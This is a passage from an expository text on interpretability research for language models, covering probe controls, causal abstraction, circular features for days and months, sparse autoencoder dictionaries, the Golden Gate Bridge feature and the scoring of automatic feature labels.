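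Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure it. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

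selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large non-linear probe learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Nor is it evidence against this, since a flexible probe would also score well on a network that did represent them.

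Other researchers agreed that probes need controls but disliked this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task. The task therefore rewards memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the activations, which accounts for the effort needed to extract the labels as well as the probe's accuracy.

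A control also has to test for the particular shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task. Earlier states helped more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better with the real labels.

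The equivalent for Othello would be to shuffle the boards among games of the same length, because the number of moves alone determines how full the board is. In a related comparison by Nanda and colleagues, choosing the most common state for each square at each point in the game was 61.8% accurate, while their linear probe was 99.6% accurate.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Controls of this kind can show that a fact is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Researchers rely on interventions to show use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions have a similar weakness if the method for finding the feature is too flexible.

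They examined causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher replaces part of the network's activations with those from a second input, as in the Paris and Rome example, and checks whether the answer changes as it would if one step of the algorithm had taken its value from the second input. To find the right part to replace, the researcher trains a reversible map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates.

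Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can take any form, the test is empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the steps of the algorithm, in the right order.
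- The network gives the correct answers.

Under these conditions, the right map will make the network match any algorithm for the task perfectly, but the map then does the computation instead of the network. Roughly, each input has distinct activations, so the map can identify the input and then make the swap produce whatever answer the algorithm requires.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben were in the kitchen. Ben handed a cup to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the right name. With a flexible non-linear map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm almost perfectly. With a linear map, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

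A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss features that the network represents non-linearly, but allowing any map makes it possible to "find" an algorithm that isn't there. Some features, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, don't fit on a single direction, which is a reason not to rule out everything more complex. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is good reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise a trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

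They also found that the match was poor when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the map's training. The map had learned particular names instead of a general way to find the right one.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a similar answer. Geiger helped develop the method that Sutter and colleagues criticise. He and his co-authors accept the theorem and compare it to an old argument in philosophy that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, since the map gives control over the network's answers, but they deny that every such claim is explanatory. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, a child who has learned to judge whether two shapes match and whether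 two faces match, and to compare the two judgements, should be able to do the same with arrows.

That standard is sensible, and the Othello results partly meet it. The probes were trained on ordinary positions, but the interventions also worked on boards that no legal game can reach.

A linear map is not completely safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a swap can join two unrelated directions. In their example, one neuron in a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no effect on anything. Another direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". With invented numbers, let the first value be −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and let the network write "are" whenever the second value is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so their second value is −0.5:

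man = (−1, −0.5), woman = (1, −0.5)

The network correctly writes "is" after both. Suppose a researcher copies only the part of the woman's activations along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the man's. The woman's activations differ from the man's by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the man's activations gives (0, 0.5), and the network writes "are". This makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, even though the gender neuron does nothing. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that a standard search with linear maps found such "parasite features" in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

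The "mine" direction in Othello-GPT is less likely to be a parasite. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, whereas the search for a parasite trains the direction to change the network's answers. They also predicted a whole list of legal moves, not a choice between two words. A stricter test would isolate the part of the "mine" direction that distinguishes real positions from one another, and check that this part alone changes which moves the network predicts as legal.

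## Days of the week arranged in a circle: features that are curves

Othello-GPT stores the owner of a square along a single direction, which suits a disc that is either "mine" or "yours". The days of the week don't fit on a line so easily, because Sunday comes just before Monday but would sit at the opposite end. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some language models place the days around a circle instead. If Monday is day 0, an ideal version of this circle puts day k at

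(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

| Day | k | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Adding two days is a rotation by two-sevenths of a full turn, or θ = 4π/7. It moves a point (x, y) to

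(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

Since cos θ is −0.22 and sin θ is 0.97, rotating by θ moves Monday from (1, 0) to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. The same rotation moves Saturday to (1, 0), which is Monday. On a number line, Saturday plus two would be day 7, and getting back to Monday would require a further step of subtracting 7.

The first coordinate is −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, so it doesn't distinguish them by itself. A slightly tilted direction can give every day a different value, but the values don't follow calendar order. With a tilt of π/14, the days from highest to lowest are Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Adding two days then lowers the value for Monday and raises it for Friday, so no fixed step along that direction corresponds to "two days later".

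### Finding the circles and moving a day

Engels and colleagues started with sparse autoencoders for two language models, the small GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape the points formed. Days and months formed circles in both models. The years of the twentieth century also formed a circle in GPT-2.

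A two-dimensional plot may show two separate features rather than a single two-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two parts that vary independently or two parts that never occur together. The circle for days of the week meets this definition because its coordinates constrain each other. If the first coordinate is −0.22, for example, the second has only two possible values. The researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 entries on approximate versions of both criteria, and the circles for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They don't know why they found so few other groups they could interpret.

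Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, another open model, got 29 weekday and 143 month questions right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having them is not enough to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe to read the two coordinates from the activations at the day's name. They then replaced, for example, Monday's point with Thursday's and set the rest of the activations at that word to their average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle to identify the day, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying all the activations from a Thursday prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored an average of 2.58 higher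 than the old one on the model's logarithmic scale, making it about 13 times as likely. A probe restricted to the plane found by the autoencoder gave a difference of 2.01, or about 7 times as likely.

### Adding on a clock

This intervention shows that the models read the day from a circle, but not that they add by rotating it. Small networks can do so. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work, including a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and others, on networks trained only to add two numbers and keep the remainder, as in 5 + 4 = 2 when counting in sevens. These networks place both numbers on circles and combine them like movements of a clock hand. If the numbers a and b have angles α and β, the sum has the coordinates

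cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The products make the result non-linear in the inputs. The network can then score each candidate answer c by cos(2π(a + b − c)/7), which is 1 for the correct answer and 0.62 for each of its two neighbours. Adding the score from a second circle, on which each number moves two-sevenths of a turn instead of one, widens this gap. The correct answer then scores 2 in total, and each neighbour, still the closest competitor, scores 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40.

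*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the large language model Llama-3.1-8B instead adds months as ordinary numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from the month question into the sum, the model never wrote a month, and in over 60% of cases it wrote the expected number or, oddly, that number plus 100.

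This also shows where some of the model's mistakes occur. When the model wrongly answered questions about months, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of attempts. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

This account also involves circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On those three circles, 14 sits at positions 0, 4 and 4. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons do most of the computation in the layer that performs the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Two of these neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

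This is consistent with the earlier intervention, because moving the point from August to October changes the number that goes into the sum, however the model adds. But on this account, the circle only stores the month, and the arithmetic happens elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

A drawing of a circle also suggests that the points between two days mean something, perhaps a time of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the point towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along a curve fitted through the activations match distances between the model's outputs. ("Manifold" is the general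 word for a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions.)

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days of the week are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved activations steadily around the curve in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The change was smoother in a late layer, but activations there determine the output almost directly. Part of the step-like pattern arises because the model has only seven day names to choose from, although some of it remained when they removed those names from the comparison.

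Their test of time of day is more convincing. Adding a clock time to the sentence shifted the day's point by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. The researchers then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved Wednesday's point up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by about a minute. Moving the point the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model seems to represent the time of day somewhere other than the circle.

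Uncertainty about the day doesn't put points in the gaps between days either. When a sentence left it unclear whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the point moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. Because days are discrete, Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous quantity such as colour would behave differently.

### Counting characters in a line

The position in a line of text is closer to a continuous quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. The model can't see the page and receives words and word fragments only as code numbers. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which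 fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, which is too long.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count of characters so far in a line, from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the averages don't lie on a straight line. It took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Substituting a different count within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". Removing the six dimensions did substantial damage only where a line break came next.

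One advantage of a curve is that it can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without very large activations. On a straight line, 150 counts would either sit too close together to tell apart or need very large activations at the far end.

The other advantage is that curves make it easier to compare the count with the width of the line. Attention heads, the components that move information between words, compare two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If the count and the width were each stored as a single number, a count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and a count of 60 would give 3,000. The result keeps growing with the count, so it doesn't indicate when the line is full. For two points on a circle of radius 1, the same operation gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the points coincide.

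Haiku uses a more elaborate version of this. An attention head rotates the curve for the character count relative to the curve for the line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is strongest shortly before the line is full. A single head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two cases.

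### Why a dictionary cuts a curve into pieces

The autoencoder that Gurnee and colleagues used represents this curve with ten dictionary entries, each active over a limited range. One covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65.

The circle of days shows why this happens. Suppose a dictionary has four entries that point right, up, left and down. Opposite directions need separate entries because this kind of autoencoder can't use a negative amount of an entry. Wednesday is then 0.22 of "left" plus 0.97 of "up", and every day except Monday needs two active entries. A dictionary with one entry per day needs seven entries in total but only one active at a time. Training rewards having few entries active at once, so it favours the second dictionary, even though that dictionary leaves out how the days are related on the circle.

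In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. In "capture", a small fixed group of entries covers the whole curve, as in the first dictionary. In "shattering", separate entries cover separate stretches, as in the second. In "dilution", many overlapping entries cover the curve together. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well growing groups of entries could rebuild curves for several concepts. On average, the fit kept improving as the number of entries rose well beyond the number of dimensions the curves occupied, which indicates dilution.

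In Bhalla and colleagues' results for years, some entries responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone reading the entries one by one could accurately label one "years ending in 7", but that would look like a strange thing for a model to represent. They add that steering with a single entry can push the activations off the curve, which may explain why such steering is often unreliable.

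They try to put the pieces back together by looking at which entries are active at the same time. Let sᵢ be +1 if entry i is active and −1 if it is not. They fit the probability of each pattern of active and inactive entries as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of entries. The number hᵢ accounts for how often an entry is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two entries. Entries for Monday and Tuesday would rarely be active together, so their J should be strongly negative. Either a strongly negative or a strongly positive J is evidence that two entries belong to the same circle.

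In a comparison on days, colours and temperature, this method and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three groups best. Grouping entries by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed. The comparison was small, with only three entries per concept. On a full dictionary, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group about measurement error in science that nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of regrouping a workaround, because entries that respond to several things blur the pattern.

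### Squares and products

Two newer designs change the autoencoder itself. An entry in a standard one measures how far the activations x extend along a direction w, and replaces negative results with zero:

z = max(0, w · x)

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use sums of squares instead:

z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

For the week, v₁ and v₂ are the two axes of the circle, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. Then z is the sum of the squared coordinates, which is 1 for every day (0.05 + 0.95 for Wednesday). One entry covers the whole circle, but its value shows only that the word is a day. A reader has to look at the point's position in the plane to see which day. Squaring also removes the sign, so the entry gives the same value for x and −x.

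On Qwen 3.5, a small language model, entries that combined several squares rebuilt the activations more accurately than entries with one square, and entries with no limit on the combination did best. Autoencoders trained with similar sparsity settings agreed by more than 90% on the overall space they described, but individual entries agreed by only 15–50%, so retraining with another setting would produce a different list of entries. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so it isn't yet clear whether the model uses the shapes these entries find.

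Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the standard way of computing each z and change how the autoencoder rebuilds the activations:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ aᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢ zⱼ bᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢ zⱼ zₖ gᵢⱼₖ

Without the last two terms, this is an ordinary sparse autoencoder, in which each active entry adds its own direction aᵢ. Those two terms add further directions when two or three entries are active together. In the paper's example, "star" and "coffee" can jointly produce a direction for "Starbucks" that neither produces alone. The pairs and triples build their directions from a small shared set of components, because giving each one an independent direction would take far too many numbers. For GPT-2, the two terms add only 3% to the size of the autoencoder.

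Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models by using its entries to classify texts. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was about 8% higher on average than that of standard autoencoders, and its reconstruction error was similar. The pair terms seem to capture more than how often entries appear together, since their strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with that frequency. In a standard autoencoder, the ordinary statistical association between entries had a correlation of 0.82 with it.

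PolySAE mainly addresses combinations, and it helps only partly with curves. Its pair terms include the square of each entry, so a single entry can trace a parabola, z·a + λ₂z²·b. But each z is still computed from one direction, so an entry based on the first coordinate of the week's circle would reconstruct Wednesday and Saturday, which share that coordinate, as the same point. Bilinear autoencoders suit the circle better, but the two papers' scores measure different things, so they don't show which design is better overall.

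### Still linear, in several dimensions

A circular feature is arguably still consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, because each of its two coordinates is a weighted sum of activations. The representation is then linear but needs two directions. Engels and colleagues accept this. They say that their features are linear in that they lie within a flat space of few dimensions, and non-linear only in that this space has more than one dimension.

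So the disagreement is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. The sum −0.22x + 0.97y equals 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so whether it is Wednesday is linearly represented, and so is whether it is the weekend. For a course that meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, no single weighted sum separates the days with a class from those without, because they are interleaved around the circle. Determining whether a day has a class takes another non-linear step, even though the circle contains all the information.

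The defence also doesn't help a researcher who looks for one direction and finds a good one. In Haiku, the linear probe's R² of 0.985 accurately measured what can be read from the activations. But a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the values lie along a straight line, and would have missed the rotation that detects the end of a line of text.

### What a drawing gives the reader

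A reader can understand a circle of days without knowing anything about neural networks. They can see that Sunday is next to Monday and work out what should happen if a researcher moves a point from one day to another. But the drawing needs a caption that cautions against two assumptions the reader will probably make: that Monday evening lies on the way to Tuesday, and that the model adds days by going round the circle. Experiments by Gupta and by Feucht and their colleagues count against both assumptions for Llama-3.1-8B.

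Ideal shapes can also be a poor fit for a model's actual curves. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's curve for character counts with an ideal helix. Over counts from 20 to 300, the fit had an R² of 0.18. After training to make the curve more like the helix, the model's line breaks were off by an average of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after training on the task itself.

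A harder problem is that a researcher has to guess the variable before plotting anything. The circle appears when the researcher labels the points with days, and the twisting curve appears when the researcher sorts them by character count. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes without consulting the dictionary entries and made little progress, because they had chosen quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The entries, though fragmented, helped them find the right variable. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the approach becomes difficult for concepts with no obvious scale.

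A lender's network might well arrange applicants along a curve according to how badly their repayment dates fit when their income arrives. If nobody thought to look at timing, the plot would show a curve of unlabelled dots, and the refused farmer would learn nothing from it. Automatic grouping can reveal that such a curve exists, but a person or another model still has to work out what changes along it.

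Even when the variable is known, a drawing of the circle may explain little more than a sentence would. Researchers could test this by showing one group of people the circle, telling another group that the model treats the days as a repeating sequence, and comparing how well each group predicts the model's answers after an intervention.

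## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet: dictionaries with written labels

The days of the week were easy to label because researchers already knew what to look for. A large dictionary may have millions of entries, too many for people to study one by one, so a language model usually writes a short label for each. The best-known entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024.

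### A dictionary with three entries

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder works out an amount zᵢ for each dictionary entry from a layer's activations x. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the entries' directions aᵢ in those amounts:

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ), x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ aᵢ

The constant cᵢ sets how large the weighted sum wᵢ · x must be before the entry becomes active.

Training sets all the weights, constants and directions so as to minimise the following loss, averaged over many texts:

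loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ ‖aᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using entries, and λ sets its strength. The factor ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. Without it, training could shrink the penalty by making the amounts tiny and the directions very long.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons. A text about San Francisco produces the activations (3, 0), a text about bridges produces (0, 4), and a text about the Golden Gate Bridge produces (3, 4). The constant b is zero, and every direction has length 1.

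| Entry | Amount z | Direction a | z for (3, 0) | z for (0, 4) | z for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | max(0, x₁ − ¾x₂) | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridges | max(0, x₂ − 4⁄3 x₁) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | max(0, 5⁄3 x₁ + 5⁄4 x₂ − 5) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The dictionary reconstructs all three texts perfectly. It could do so without the third entry, since 3 of "San Francisco" plus 4 of "bridges" also makes (3, 4). But the penalty would then be 7λ instead of 5λ, so training favours a specific entry when the dictionary has room for one. The encoder can still make mistakes, such as giving the third entry an amount of 5 for an unusually strong San Francisco text at (6, 0).

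The penalty also makes the amounts too small. If one entry with a direction of length 1 should have the amount t, the loss for an amount z is (t − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = t − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a true amount of 5 becomes 4.95, and any amount below 0.05 becomes 0. Templeton and colleagues believe that this shrinkage significantly harms the reconstruction.

### Thirty-four million entries

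Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from Sonnet's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token (a word or part of a word). The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% lies outside the dictionary and has no label.

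In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million working entries. These still missed some concepts. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found entries for only about 60% of them. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

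The bridge entry was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active, but more weakly, on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. When the team gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, this entry had the highest average activation in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text.

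To measure how well the label fitted, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score about 1,000 activations. A score of 0 meant that the label was irrelevant to the whole passage, and 3 meant that it cleanly identified the text that activated the entry. Strong activations fitted the label very well, and weak ones less well. They argue that strong activations matter most to the model's behaviour, and that setting very weak ones to zero can improve the fit with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. But they chose this entry and three others for their straightforward meanings. They also found it hard to measure how reliably an entry responds when its concept is present, and offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

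To steer the model, they split the activations at every token into the dictionary's reconstruction and the leftover error, fixed the bridge entry at a chosen amount, and added the two parts back together. At ten times the entry's normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is separate evidence for the label, which was based only on texts that activated the entry. However, interesting effects usually required amounts outside the normal range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the entry does in ordinary use. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense.

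### Writing and scoring a label

A person can refine a label by testing new inputs. One entry in Sonnet responded to the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a program, which suggested that it detected typing errors. But it did not respond to misspellings in ordinary English, and it also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs in code. The label "errors in code" fits all of these results. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the entry, the model reported an error in a program that had none.

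Nobody can do this by hand for 12 million entries. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. One language model, the explainer, reads texts that strongly activate the entry and writes a label. Another, the simulator, uses only the label to predict the entry's activations on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

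Paulo and colleagues later proposed scores that take less compute. These are based on detection or on "fuzzing", in which a model sees texts with certain words marked and judges whether the marked words activate the entry.

The score depends heavily on the test texts. Suppose an entry responds to the letters "coff" and the explainer, shown only the strongest examples, labels it "coffee". The test has five texts about coffee, with activations of 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8, and five random texts with activations of 0. The simulator predicts 10 for every coffee text and 0 for the others, so the correlation is 0.99. Then replace four of the random texts with texts about coffins, each with an activation of 6. The simulator still predicts 0 for these, so the label is badly wrong on four of the ten texts, but the correlation is still 0.75.

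Random test texts create another problem for rare features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine an entry that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. If the test uses 1,000 random tokens, there is about a 90% chance that none activates the entry. The label "Socrates" would then get a perfect score if it led to a prediction of no activation on any token, and so would any other label that led to the same prediction.

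Zhang and Wang's alternative is to give a language model a label and three texts, on which the entry's activation is low, medium and high, and have the model put the texts in order of activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They tested this method on 80 artificial features by comparing the correct label's score with that of a label that swapped the high and medium examples. The correct label scored higher for all 80 features, compared with 67 in a test that used fixed bands of activation and at most 22 in tests based only on whether the feature was active.

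They then applied it to over 600 sparse autoencoders. Texts were ordered correctly 61.8% of the time for the entries that contributed most to the total activation, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang emphasise this difference because the most active entries have the most influence on explanations, but it is small and was not statistically significant for two of the seven designs they tested. For someone reading the labels, it matters more that the order was wrong over a third of the time in both groups, although telling a medium activation from a high one is hard.

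### Coffee and coffins

The "coff" example is real, except for the numbers. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public dictionaries for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has its own dictionary of about 32,000 automatically labeled entries.

The basic results held up. An entry in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences became more relevant to coffee. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Entries for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also matched their labels.

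Other entries did not match their labels. An entry in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". An entry for exposure to hazards responded just as well to the exposure of a photograph. An entry labeled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not to the word "coffee" alone.

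Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between entries. Layer 18 has five entries about coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose a set of ten terms to suit each label and measured all five entries' responses to each set, adjusted for their different ranges. The matching entry responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. Larger dictionaries do split topics into finer ones, though. In Sonnet, a single San Francisco entry in the smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven in the largest.

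The strangest example is an entry labelled "discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". It was active on 96.67% of all tokens, so its activity is almost no evidence of whether a text mentions the climate.

Steering was erratic as well. Asked to continue "My favorite sport is", the model answered baseball without steering, soccer when the tennis entry was slightly strengthened, and tennis only when it was strengthened further. These appear to be single outputs with a fixed random seed, so some of the changes may be chance. Ronge and colleagues also say that their cases are examples and not a representative sample, so they don't give a failure rate. The dictionaries are also far smaller than Sonnet's largest. Anthropic's later work was more cautious about labels. According to Ronge and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues suggested in 2024 that automatic labels should be treated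 only as hypotheses.

### Labels for networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues asked whether good label scores show that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models that had random weights and so had learned nothing from text. A language model labelled 100 entries from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing.

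In many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained ones. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a dictionary can have an entry for "coffee", and the label "the word coffee" will predict well when that entry is active. Heap and colleagues ran a control that replaced each word with fresh random numbers every time it appeared. Without that regularity, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

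A different measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. If p is the share of an entry's total activation that falls on a given token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

An entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the entries there were more abstract. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in later layers.

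Heap and colleagues conclude that an average label score cannot show that dictionaries for trained models contain learned features, but they do not conclude that these dictionaries are worthless. Their result also has limits, since the gap between trained and random networks was wider for small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that label scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

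The comparison doesn't undermine the bridge entry, because nothing in a random network should make it respond in the same way to a Greek sentence, a Russian sentence and a photograph. But an average score of, say, 0.8 across a whole dictionary could come mostly from entries for single words, which readers could have found with a text search.

### Labels for image features

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the explainer and simulator to pictures. They divided each photograph into a grid of 16 squares and had a model describe each square. For each dictionary entry, a language model read the descriptions and activations for five photographs that strongly activated the entry, then wrote a label. It used the label to predict the activations in every square of five more strongly activating photographs and five random ones.

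The researchers tried three kinds of sparse autoencoder on three image models and three sets of photographs. All 27 combinations reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in the activations, but their average label scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, so good reconstruction does not guarantee good labels. Other common measures of a dictionary's quality did not correlate strongly with the label score either.

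The low scores may be partly due to the descriptions, which leave out much of what is in a picture. The descriptions did carry some information, since shuffling them reduced the score in one setting from 0.35 to about zero.

A small survey compared the method with people. Participants worked out what two entries responded to, then predicted how active the entries would be in new photographs. Most correctly identified "branches" and "water", but their predictions were only moderately accurate, with average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the actual activations. The language model's correlations were 0.66 and 0.88. People and the language model tended to do well on the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.62 across 14 photographs, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement may be weak or very strong.

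### What an entry reads and what it writes

All these labels describe what activates an entry, which may differ from what the entry does. In Templeton and colleagues' analysis of two prompts, the correlation between an entry's activation and the effect of switching it off was only 0.12, so a very active entry could have little influence on the next word.

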